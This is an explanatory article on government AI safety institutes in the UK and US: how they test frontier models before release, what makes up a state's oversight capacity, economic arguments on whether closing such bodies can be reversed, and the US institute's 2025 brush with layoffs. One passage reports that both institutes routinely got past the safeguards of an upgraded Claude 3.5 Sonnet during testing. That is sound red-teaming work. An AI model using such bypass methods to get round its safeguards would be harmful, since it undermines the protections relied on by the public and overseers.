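# Loss of state oversight capacity when AI safety institutions are cut or repurposed

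## AI safety institutes and what their capacity consists of

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to compel or forbid anything. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and a year later about ten jurisdictions had one or a similar body. The institutes gave governments the ability to test what frontier models (the most capable AI models in existence) can do, sometimes before their public release. Previously, that ability had existed mostly within a few companies. A government can give it up by closing the institute, shrinking it, assigning it another task or ignoring its advice. What the state loses, and how much it could later regain, depends on what capacity the institute had.

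### Origins in the UK and the US

The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. On 2 November, during an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, ministers made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK Government, 2023) set out the reasons. Most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some questions also required knowledge that only a state holds. Without knowing what the security services know, for example, it is hard to judge whether a model's advice would really help someone build a weapon. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. It would not act as a regulator,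 declare any system safe, or take responsibility for release decisions.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute at the same summit a day earlier, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit*. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). It was meant to support the department's duties under an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that week. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director.

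In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) reported that the US institute had around a dozen staff and $10 million, while the UK institute had dozens of researchers and around £100 million. They grouped both with Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, as technical bodies inside government with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They saw the lack of powers as partly an advantage, because it spared small teams of experts the procedures and political fights that come with regulating an industry.

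### How a test of a frontier model runs

The US and UK institutes depended on developers' consent for access to models, because no law in either country required developers to hand them over for testing. The US institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their release, and the institute planned to suggest ways to make them safer. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The UK institute also relied on promises. In 2023, leading companies pledged to give the taskforce priority access, and later that year at Bletchley they agreed to work with governments on testing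 their next models.

Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies agreed partly because turning a government tester away might lead to stricter rules later. If that is right, access depends partly on whether companies still expect such rules, which institute staff do not control.

Outside testers have little time to test a model before its public release, so the UK AI Safety Institute did much of the work in advance. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute says its staff wrote, reviewed and approved the experiments and a draft of the report before they started to set up the model. They also ran the same tests on models already in public use and compared the results with human performance, because scores are hard to interpret without a baseline.

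Next, the developer gives the institute access to the model. The public chat window is not enough, because a model that refuses a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it, and a determined user may find a way past the refusal. The UK institute therefore asked for a version of the model not trained to refuse, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a way to train the model further, and regular talks with the company's engineers. It listed these as conditions for a good test, but not every company necessarily met them.

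The institute planned to test models in stages, under a scheme it was still piloting in 2024. Automated question sets came first and took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they showed a worrying jump in ability, staff would spend another week or two trying by hand to draw out the model's best performance. The most serious cases would take several weeks. Specialists would attack the model's safeguards, or the institute would run a trial of whether people with the model's help did better at a risky task than people with only a search engine.

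The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) did much of this when they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in the set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They fixed those faults, ran the full set, and wrote up what they found. The US institute gave the model 40 public cybersecurity challenges, of which it solved 32.5%, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them written privately. At the "apprentice" level of difficulty, the new model solved 36%, compared with 29% for the best comparison model. Both institutes also got round the safeguards they tested, in most cases or routinely, using known methods or their own.

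The US and UK institutes gave their findings to Anthropic before the company released the model on 22 October 2024. They published them on 19 November in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, except for the UK institute's biology results, which it withheld. Neither institute had a say in whether the model was released, and both warned that their results did not indicate whether it was safe or fit for release. They expected ordinary users, with more time, to find more ways past the safeguards. In December they published the results of a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1 model.

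### Five parts of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is a state's practical ability to find out what a technology can do and to act on what it learns. Headcount and budget are poor measures of it. It consists of expert staff, access to models and developers, institutional memory, tools and secure computing, and standing, meaning that someone is obliged to consider the findings. A state can lose any one of these and keep the rest.

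In a progress report of early 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute gave its team's combined years of frontier AI experience as its core measure of performance. The total had risen from 150 in November to 168 in January. In the same report, the institute announced that David Krueger, who had helped set it up, was returning to academic work. People with these skills can find work elsewhere, and when they leave they take tacit knowledge with them, which is know-how they have not written down and often could not fully write down. The hand-checking in the Claude test relied on such knowledge, because somebody had to judge whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly written prompt. An institute that loses these people may still have its computers and its agreements with developers but be unable to design new tests.

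An institute can also lose access to models while keeping all its experts. The August 2024 memoranda let the US institute see models before release, but if a company stopped providing them, staff could test only the models it had already released. They would then learn about a dangerous ability no earlier than the public did.

Institutional memory is what an organisation retains of its past work, in records and in people. For a testing body, much of it is old scores. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the UK institute reported that it had put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models from 2021 to 2023, and that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60%. Neither score would be very informative without the other. To extend the series, a later team needs the same questions, the earlier results and an account of how the test was run. Even a well-staffed institute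 with good access could lose all this in a careless reorganisation, and if a developer has since withdrawn an old model, no one can repeat the missing test.

The UK institute says its tools took thousands of hours to build. In *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, the government announced the public release of one of them, Inspect, which the institute uses to write and run its tests. Anyone can keep using Inspect whatever happens to the institute, but this is not true of the private question sets, which lose their value if developers see them, or the secure systems on which staff handle unreleased models under code names. Large tests also need computing power. The UK institute had priority on the government's national AI computing service, and a minister could give that priority to someone else without dismissing any researchers.

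Standing is the least visible of the five. In an October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, the White House (2024) ordered the US institute to try to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, share the results with the president's national security adviser, and report to the president at least once a year. It also made the institute the government's main channel for telling a developer that a model could seriously harm public safety. The memorandum made the testing order "subject to private sector cooperation", and the Center for Health Security's (2024) summary highlighted the word "voluntary" in the passages on testing. The institute was therefore assured of a reader in the White House, but companies could ignore its advice. A later president could withdraw the White House's attention as well, and the staff would then be writing much the same report with no assured reader.

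### Abolition, cut, repurposing and sidelining

Governments can weaken an AI safety institute in four ways, each of which does different damage. Suppose a country has an institute of sixty people who test whether frontier models can help users hack or make biological weapons.

If a minister abolishes an AI safety institute in June, then by autumn its staff could have found other jobs, its agreements with developers could have lapsed because the institute no longer exists, and its files could be in a national archive where no one knows how to interpret them.

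A cut takes away an institute's staff or money. For example, if the finance ministry halves the budget, the director might keep the hacking tests and lay off the biologists. The institute would keep its name but could no longer assess biological risks, one of the two areas it covered.

Repurposing changes an institute's mission but keeps the organisation. For example, a new minister might keep all sixty staff but ask them to help exporters by measuring how the country's own models compare with foreign ones. The institute would keep its skills, machines and agreements, at least for a while, but its tests of models' weapons-related capabilities would go out of date.

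An institute is sidelined when it keeps its staff and mission but someone withholds or ignores its findings. For example, the institute's sixty staff might test a new model, find that it gives real help to hackers, and send a report to the ministry, where an official files it without telling the developer or the public.

A staff count would show only the first two kinds, so it is more useful to check whether the state can still answer the questions it could answer before, and whether the answers reach someone who can act. A change that fails this check may still be defensible. Araujo and colleagues record complaints that the early institutes were too narrow, duplicated the work of standards bodies and were too close to the industry they tested, and a government that accepts those complaints could merge or redirect its institute in good faith. Some of the four kinds are also harder for a later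 government to reverse, since a minister can restore a budget in a day but cannot order former staff to return.

### Executive decision and statute

The Commerce Department set up the US institute under a presidential order, without a law from Congress. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that "simple department-level action" could therefore change the institute's scope or end it. A president can revoke an order with a signature, and a secretary of commerce can redirect an office by memo. Repealing a statute normally requires public votes in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, which takes months and gives opponents time to organise.

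Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election on a platform that included repealing Biden's order. *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, an article by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, reported that members of both parties were trying to make the institute permanent before he took office. Committees in the Senate and the House had each advanced a bill to authorise its work, and more than sixty organisations joined an appeal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, for Congress to pass legislation authorising the institute. Neither bill had become law when that Congress ended in January 2025.

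A statute would have given the two bodies only partial protection, since Congress can underfund a body that exists in law, and no law can make a minister take a report seriously. Executive decision also let the British government go from announcing a taskforce to opening an institute in about seven months, and it left both bodies free to change their tests as the models changed. But it also left later officeholders free to change the bodies themselves.

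The UK institute was also created by ministers. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, welcomed a government plan to give it a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. As of January 2025, the government had not yet carried out the plan.

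## The argument that dismantling an institution is hard to reverse

After an AI safety institute closes, the state's ability to test models may come back slowly, and perhaps too late to be of use, even if one minister can close the institute by a simple decision and another can reopen it the same way. Economists have studied the same problem in forests, ships and aircraft factories, and their work supports some parts of the argument that closure is hard to reverse better than others.

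### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of an institute's oversight capacity lies in its people, its relationships with developers and its institutional memory.
2. These disappear faster than a government can rebuild them.
3. The government may need them before it has rebuilt them.
4. Keeping them costs little compared with lacking them at that moment.
5. Closing the institute therefore removes a choice that keeping it would leave open.

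The UK institute's managers evidently accepted the premise about people, since they judged the institute's performance mainly by how experienced its staff were. In February 2025, when news outlets reported planned layoffs at NIST, Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, warned that the cuts would badly damage the government's ability to study AI risks just when it most needed the expertise. But a later government might repair even severe damage within months, so the claim that the damage lasts needs separate evidence.

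Some of an institute's capacity, such as published testing software, survives a closure, but the rest takes time to rebuild. A new institute has to recruit staff and put them through security vetting, get developers to agree again to share unreleased models, and work out from surviving notes how the earlier team ran its tests. Full testing of a frontier model requires staff, access and tools, so it can't resume until all three are back in place.

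### When a loss counts as irreversible

The loss of an institution is irreversible for a given purpose when restoring it would take longer than the time available for that purpose. Restoration time runs from the decision to rebuild until the institution can again do what it did before. This definition is more useful than one that requires permanence, which would cover hardly any losses, because a government with enough money and patience could rebuild almost any institute.

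Suppose an institute would take two years to restore. A government could restore it in time to get advice on a bill that parliament will debate in three years, but not in time to learn whether a model due for release in six weeks can help users attack power grids. The same loss is reversible for the first purpose and irreversible for the second, so anyone who calls a closure irreversible should be able to name the purpose and the deadline. A few losses are irreversible whatever the deadline, such as the chance to test a model that its developer has since withdrawn.

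Rebuilding a closed institute can't begin until someone decides to do it, and that decision may come late. Part of an institute's work is to warn ministers of sudden advances, so a government that has closed its institute may learn of a dangerous capability only after someone has used it, unless a company or an outside evaluator raises the alarm first. It then has less time to respond than a government that kept its testers, and must wait longer before it can test anything.

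Restoration time also depends partly on how much effort a government makes, so any estimate has to assume a level of effort. A government that pays salaries close to those of AI companies, or speeds up security vetting, will rebuild sooner than one that does neither.

### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea using the example of a wilderness area that could be developed. Developers can build later, but nobody can restore the wilderness once they have built on it. If people will later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it now has additional value because they can still act on what they learn. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened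 public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

An invented example shows why averages mislead. Suppose a government will learn next year whether frontier models have become dangerous enough for state testing to matter, and it puts the chance at 20%. A working institute will be worth £100 million to the government if they have, and nothing otherwise. The institute costs £10 million to keep open this year and £30 million to run afterwards. A minister who works with averages would compare an expected benefit of £20 million with costs of £40 million and close the institute.

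That calculation includes £30 million that the government would not have to spend if the danger failed to appear, because the minister could close the institute next year. Keeping it open for now costs £10 million and gives a 20% chance of a net gain of £70 million, which is worth £14 million on average. Waiting therefore leaves the government £4 million ahead on average, whereas the minister's first calculation gave a loss of £20 million. The £24 million difference is the value of being able to decide later.

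The minister would be right to close the institute at once if the chance of danger were below about 14%, because the option would then be worth less than £10 million. The decision also depends on the cost of rebuilding. If the government could rebuild a closed institute in time for an extra £40 million, closing it now and rebuilding only if the danger appeared would be worth £6 million on average, which is better than keeping it. In this example, keeping the institute is better only if rebuilding would cost more than £50 million extra or take too long. Option value therefore measures how much is at stake if an institute is hard to rebuild, but it is not evidence that rebuilding is hard.

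The OECD says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that this kind of option value arises only where uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn occur together. It adds that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A government cannot recover the money it spends on an institute this year, including money spent on specialised equipment that has no other use. If it would learn nothing useful by waiting, it would spend £10 million without gaining any option value of this kind.

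The 1974 reasoning fits an all-or-nothing choice such as abolition better than a budget cut of 10% or 20%. When the choice is a matter of degree, it is no longer certain that a decision-maker should lean towards the more reversible option. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research organisation Resources for the Future, presents results suggesting that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. It also identifies an exception for cases where the decision-maker is very reluctant to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

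The invented example also assumed that the government could close the institute next year if nobody needed it. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) gives reason to doubt this. Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 organisations he studied from the US federal government of 1923 still existed in 1973. If agencies almost never close, a minister who keeps an institute for another year is in effect keeping it permanently. The example's gain of £4 million would then turn back into a loss of £20 million, and the minister should close the institute while it is still small and has few defenders.

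Kaufman's method made agencies look safer than they are, because his count of survivors missed every organisation that the government both created and closed between 1923 and 1973. David Lewis avoided this problem in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He found that 62% of them had been terminated, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), found that the risk of termination first rises and then falls as an agency ages. The US and UK institutes were both young when a new party took office, so on this evidence they were among the easier bodies to close, and their survival is far from assured. This answers the worry that keeping an institute commits a government for ever.

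### Mothballing an institute

A government can take a middle course between running an institute at full strength and abolishing it. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analysed a similar choice for businesses in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). The owner of a ship that is losing money can keep sailing it, lay it up or scrap it. Laying it up (mothballing) has an initial cost, a modest annual cost for upkeep and a further cost to return the ship to service. Scrapping it ends the upkeep, but the owner must buy another ship to return to the trade.

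In the model, mothballing a ship makes sense when upkeep costs much less than sailing at a loss and reactivation costs much less than a new ship. Otherwise, the owner should keep sailing until conditions are bad enough to justify scrapping. Because every switch costs money and freight rates may recover, the owner should also accept some losses before mothballing or scrapping a ship, and should wait until rates are well above the break-even point before reactivating it. In their study of shipping capacity, Alizadeh, Strandenes and Thanopoulou describe mothballing, or lay-up, as a way to limit losses without giving up ships when the resale market is poor.

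Guerra, Kort and colleagues (2018) found that mothballing is the best choice only if prices are uncertain enough and have a strong enough upward trend. If the need for model testing corresponds to the price, both conditions look plausible for AI. Models are quickly becoming more capable, and nobody knows when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

An institute is harder to mothball than a ship because testers with nothing to test take other jobs. Keeping it ready to restart therefore means paying a core team to do real work, such as running standard tests on models already in public use, maintaining its private question sets and old results, and staying in touch with developers. For an institute that spends mostly on salaries, this could cost a sizeable fraction of the full budget, and a smaller team would have to drop more subjects.

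A reduced institute may also give false assurance. The public and ministers in other departments may assume the government still checks frontier models, when the remaining staff can check only a few of them for a few risks. A developer could cite a shallow government test as evidence that its product is safe. The US and UK institutes warned against this in their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but most people who hear that a government has tested a model will not read the report.

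This is a good reason not to keep an institute's name after its capacity has gone, but a weaker reason to dismantle capacity that still exists. If the government closes the institute, developers will go on publishing their own test results, which may reassure the public even though no state body is there to check them. A government that mothballs an institute can also reduce the danger by announcing which tests it has stopped running.

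### How long it takes to rebuild a staff

A simple calculation shows how a sudden loss of staff can take a long time to reverse. Suppose a hypothetical institute has 40 experienced testers and 24 of them leave after a cut, so 16 remain. A new government then decides to rebuild. It hires 12 people a year, spread through the year, and each needs a year to become experienced. Meanwhile, 15% of the experienced testers leave every year for ordinary reasons.

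| End of year | Experienced testers with 12 hires a year | Experienced testers with 30 hires a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 23.6 | 41.6 |
| 3 | 32.0 | recovered |
| 4 | 39.2 | recovered |

The number of experienced staff falls in the first year, because people keep leaving at the usual rate and none of the recruits is experienced yet. From the second year on, 12 recruits a year complete their training, and the institute gets back to 40 experienced staff early in the fifth year. If it hires 30 people a year, it recovers in about two years.

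A government trying to rebuild an institute could hire people every year and still never restore it to its former size if it hired too slowly. An institute of 40 that loses 15% of its staff a year needs six recruits a year to stay the same size. If the government rebuilding it hired only six a year, the number of staff would approach 40 but never reach it. With five a year, it would level off at about 33.

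By contrast, keeping 16 testers speeds up the recovery in headcount by only about a year. If all 40 had left, hiring 12 a year would bring the number back to 40 in a little over five years. But this assumes that recruits train equally well without experienced colleagues to show them, for example, how to tell a weak model from a faulty test set-up. The 16 could also continue some testing in the meantime.

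These hiring rates are guesses, and the UK institute's history suggests that a determined government can hire faster. The institute built a team within months by recruiting experienced people, which removes most of the training year. It also had the support of the prime minister at the time and a large budget. A government rebuilding after a wave of dismissals might have neither, and candidates might wonder how long the new jobs would last. Two research agencies lost much of their staff when the US Department of Agriculture relocated them in 2019, so the large initial loss in the example is realistic enough.

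Four years is a long wait in a field that changes as quickly as AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks, by November 2026.

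At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in the year a recruit spends learning the job. In the two years that the faster rebuilding takes, it grows about a hundredfold, from 27 hours to about 2,700, which is more than a year of full-time work. In four years it would grow about ten thousandfold, but that figure is not a forecast, since a trend this steep may well slow before then.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if the doubling time were 10% longer, horizons would grow more than sixtyfold in two years.

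The comparison supports the premise that a government may need its testers before it can replace them. It also shows a problem with measuring recovery against the institute's earlier work. If testers took two years to regain their old standard, their tests would suit models from two years earlier. To be as useful as before, a rebuilt institute would have to replace the lost staff and catch up on the progress it had missed.

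### What studies of organisational forgetting found

Economists have tried to measure how fast know-how disappears. Organisational forgetting is the loss over time of what an organisation has learned from experience, including what it loses when people leave. The standard model uses one equation:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + last month's output

Here δ (delta) is the share of experience that survives each month. If δ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing and all its past work counts equally, but if it is lower, recent work counts for more. Researchers estimate δ by finding the value that best explains changes in productivity.

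Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced this approach in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). They studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War, and related each yard's output to its labour, equipment and past production. They estimated that only about 75% of a yard's experience survived from one month to the next. At that rate, about 3% would be left after a year. They also found that yards that started later were more productive at first, apparently because they had learned from the earlier ones. Once a yard was in production, it seemed to gain little from the others. The later yards' early advantage is mildly encouraging for a rebuilt AI safety institute, which could begin with methods that institutes in other countries had developed while it was closed.

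The shipyard estimate has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the case using detailed records from the US National Archives, which let him account for changes in the kinds of ship the yards built. He found much less forgetting and concluded that the true rate might well be zero.

In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) examined the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 airliners Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. At first the company followed a normal learning curve, and the 112th plane took about 226,000 hours of direct labour, roughly a sixth of what the first had taken. Then the hours per plane rose again. Lockheed's output had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, with layoffs when orders fell, and Benkard argued that a firm in this position often cannot rehire the same workers when orders return. Under union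 seniority rules, one vacancy could also move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs.

A model that assumed no forgetting fitted the early planes but not the later ones. When Benkard allowed experience to fade, the unexplained variation fell by more than three quarters. His preferred estimate was that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience from one month to the next, or 61% over a year. The hours needed to build each plane peaked for a second time in 1980, when output was high again. Much of the effect of Lockheed's lost experience therefore appeared when it tried to expand, and a government rebuilding an institute might see the same pattern.

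Three other economists, Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, dispute this reading of the L-1011. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) reports that they compared it with the MD-80, an airliner made by McDonnell Douglas, where Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked. On both production lines, costs rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. When the economists added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to their model, most of the apparent forgetting on the MD-80 disappeared. The apparent forgetting on the L-1011 shrank too, although they had no direct data on Lockheed's parts shortages. They also pointed out that supervisors kept working during the strikes and kept their knowledge of production. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of what happens when experienced people leave for good, as they do when a government abolishes an agency.

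In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) separated the experience an organization loses when people leave from the experience it loses when those who stay get rusty. They used Mississippi ambulance records, which named the paramedic on each call, to build each paramedic's work history from about 613,000 calls to accidents and injuries between 1991 and 2005. They measured performance on calls from 2001 to 2005 by the time it took to get the patient to hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. About 70% of an ambulance company's experience survived from one three-month period to the next, so only about a quarter of it was left after a year.

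Among paramedics who stayed, about 23% of the value of past experience faded each quarter. When a paramedic left, the company lost a further 40%. David and Brachet attributed 62% of all forgetting to turnover and the rest to fading skills. They also suggest that poor record-keeping makes both losses worse, because remaining staff lack records to refresh their memory and newcomers can't learn from them.

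The paramedic study fits the premise that an institute's capacity lies largely in its people, but the practical effect was small. A paramedic with 50% more experience got the patient to hospital about 40 seconds sooner. Ambulance work follows set protocols, and a newcomer who knows them can do most of the job. Designing a new test for a frontier model involves more judgement, so lost experience might matter more there, but neither this study nor those of shipyards and aircraft factories measured such work.

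The equation also weakens the argument, because it implies that an organisation that forgets quickly also relearns quickly. At Benkard's rate, an organisation with steady output that stops work completely loses half its experience in 17 months. If it then started again from nothing at its old rate of output, it would get back to half its former experience in 17 months too. At the shipyard rate, both changes take less than three months. A high rate of forgetting therefore does not by itself show that know-how disappears faster than it returns.

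If an institution is harder to rebuild than to dismantle, the difference comes from the practical steps of rebuilding. Twenty-four people can resign in a month, but a new team must hire staff, get them through vetting and persuade developers to provide models before it can match the old rate of output. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how long those steps take, which the studies of forgetting do not measure.

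### Fogbank

The US nuclear weapons programme had to rebuild a production capability from nothing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, needed a classified material known as Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. The government had made Fogbank in the 1980s, but in the early 1990s it decided to end production and dismantle the plant. Many of the people who had set up the original production later retired.

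The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the NNSA's attempt to start again. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the NNSA spent $69 million dealing with production problems. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late, which caused logistical difficulties for the Navy. The $69 million was small compared with the roughly $2.1 billion that the NNSA estimated it had spent on refurbishing warheads and bombs from 2003 to 2008.

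The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces a question-and-answer sheet in which the NNSA quotes GAO as saying that the agency "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". GAO had blamed sparse records and the departure of almost all the expert staff. The NNSA denied having lost the knowledge, but accepted that the retirements had made it harder to start again. The disagreement is partly about wording, because a factory can make little use of knowledge that no current employee can put into practice.

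Lost knowledge was only part of the problem. GAO found that the NNSA had recognised the danger in advance and had a sensible plan, which included opening a new plant early and practising in an existing pilot plant. But the new plant opened about a year late, partly because its schedule was unrealistic, and the agency did not use the pilot plant as planned. GAO thought better management might have avoided the delay.

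The NNSA eventually succeeded. It had been producing the material since spring 2008 and described the new product as at least as good as the old. By the test of restoration time, the loss could not be reversed before the original deadline of September 2007, but it could be reversed in time for the refurbishment programme as a whole, which could wait another year. A government that needed to test an AI model before its release could rarely wait that long.

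### Whether old expertise would still be useful

In 2008 the NNSA had to make the same material its predecessors had made in the 1980s. AI testers, however, work on systems that change every few months, so much of what they knew two years ago may no longer be worth recovering. David and Brachet argue more generally that new technology makes existing skills obsolete, so losing experienced workers does less harm. Benkard's results suggest the same. He estimated that only about 70% of production tasks overlapped between two versions of the same airliner, built in the same plants at the same time. AI models from 2024 and 2026 surely differ more than those two versions did.

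The objection is right about some of an institute's assets. Once models answer nearly all the questions in a set correctly, as they were on track to do with the UK institute's microbiology questions, the set can no longer be used to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. A government that lost such a set would lose little more than a historical baseline. Knowledge of how to get past a particular model's safeguards also goes out of date when the developer replaces that model.

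The ability to design a good test may last longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an experiment in which METR asked AI models to devise new evaluations. METR's employees found none of them useful. So as of November 2026, experienced people were still doing a part of the job that models could not, although the same models were improving very quickly at tasks with checkable answers. Relationships also outlast any one model, because a developer's engineers may trust a tester they have worked with through several releases.

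Obsolescence makes rebuilding easier in one respect. If old experience is worth little, a new recruit is not far behind a veteran, and restoration time depends mainly on hiring and access to models. But obsolescence also makes an interruption more harmful while it lasts, because the remaining staff cannot rely on what they learned before the cut. If AI models learn to design useful tests themselves, a rebuilt institute will need fewer experienced people and could recover sooner, provided developers still give it models to test.

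## The US institute in 2025: threatened layoffs, departures and a new mission

In February 2025, news outlets reported that NIST, the US institute's parent agency, was preparing mass dismissals. The institute seemed about to lose most of its staff, and some commentators assumed it would not survive. It escaped the dismissals, and in June the Commerce Department renamed it and gave it a new mission. In September it published a large evaluation of Chinese models, so it still had people who could test AI. It is harder to say whether it was still doing the job its founders had intended.

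### The first weeks of the new administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, his first day in office. The revocation did not close the institute (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*), but its future now depended largely on the new secretary of commerce, Howard Lutnick. At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists and called the agency "an essential hub of knowledge". He had also said he would review the department's AI initiatives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025).

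Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she called the institute's future "bright" on LinkedIn, though nobody outside the administration knew its plans for the institute. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had already left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, so neither the institute nor its parent agency had a permanent head when layoffs were threatened.

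The next week, governments met in Paris for an AI summit, the main international meeting on the institute's subject and the latest in a series that began at Bletchley Park. The institute's staff were not invited, according to Axios. Before she left, Kelly had spent part of her year in office building ties with other countries' institutes. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

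### The layoff reports

On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that NIST was about to dismiss its probationary employees. Axios, in *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff*, put the number at 497 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The 497 included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, a programme that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Axios wrote that the cuts would leave the institute "gutted".

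Bloomberg Government reported more cautiously that the institute "could also face cuts", and some of its sources said that officials had not yet decided how many people would lose their jobs. Neither outlet said how many of the 497 posts belonged to the institute, so the figure doesn't show how many jobs the institute itself could have lost.

Probation in the US civil service usually covers the first year or two in a job, and can also apply to people who have recently been promoted. Until it ends, employees have few rights to appeal against dismissal. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, was helping the administration to shrink agencies quickly, and probationary staff were the easiest to remove.

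Dismissing probationary employees does the most damage to new institutions. A fifty-year-old laboratory might lose some junior researchers, but the US institute had done nearly all its hiring since early 2024, and most of its employees were still on probation. The Center for AI Policy pointed out in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* that most of NIST's experts on catastrophic AI risks had only recently left the private sector. The institute could therefore have lost almost everyone even if no official opposed AI testing. Axios could not establish whether officials had singled out the institute for its work or because its staff were easy to dismiss.

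Mistaken layoffs would also have been hard to reverse. Other agencies had dismissed people and then asked them back after realising their work was essential. But Axios (2025) noted that science and technology staff might not want to return, because companies were keen to hire them.

### What happened to the staff

The outlook had improved by 27 February. Axios (2025) reported that technical staff might be safe, and that everyone at the institute counted as technical. The institute was still examining frontier models for national security risks, and no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments. Three Republican senators, Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran, had objected to deep cuts at NIST. But a spokesperson for Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said the committee's Republicans saw the institute as built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'".

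On 3 March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the number forecast. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff. The next day, Axios wrote that the institute had "so far been spared" and credited pushback from Congress, general support in the technology industry and the staff's technical expertise (*Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny*, 2025).

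The same article revealed that the institute had an agreement with xAI, Musk's AI company, which officials had signed under Biden but never announced. Some former officials and industry observers thought the agreement was a good sign for the institute, because Musk led the cost-cutting drive and now had a business relationship with one of its possible targets. They had no evidence that it influenced the decision.

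Axios had wrongly predicted that the institute would be gutted, and later described it as "narrowly dodging major DOGE cuts" in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. The threat was probably real, since Bloomberg Government's sources said some NIST employees had already received verbal notice that they would lose their jobs.

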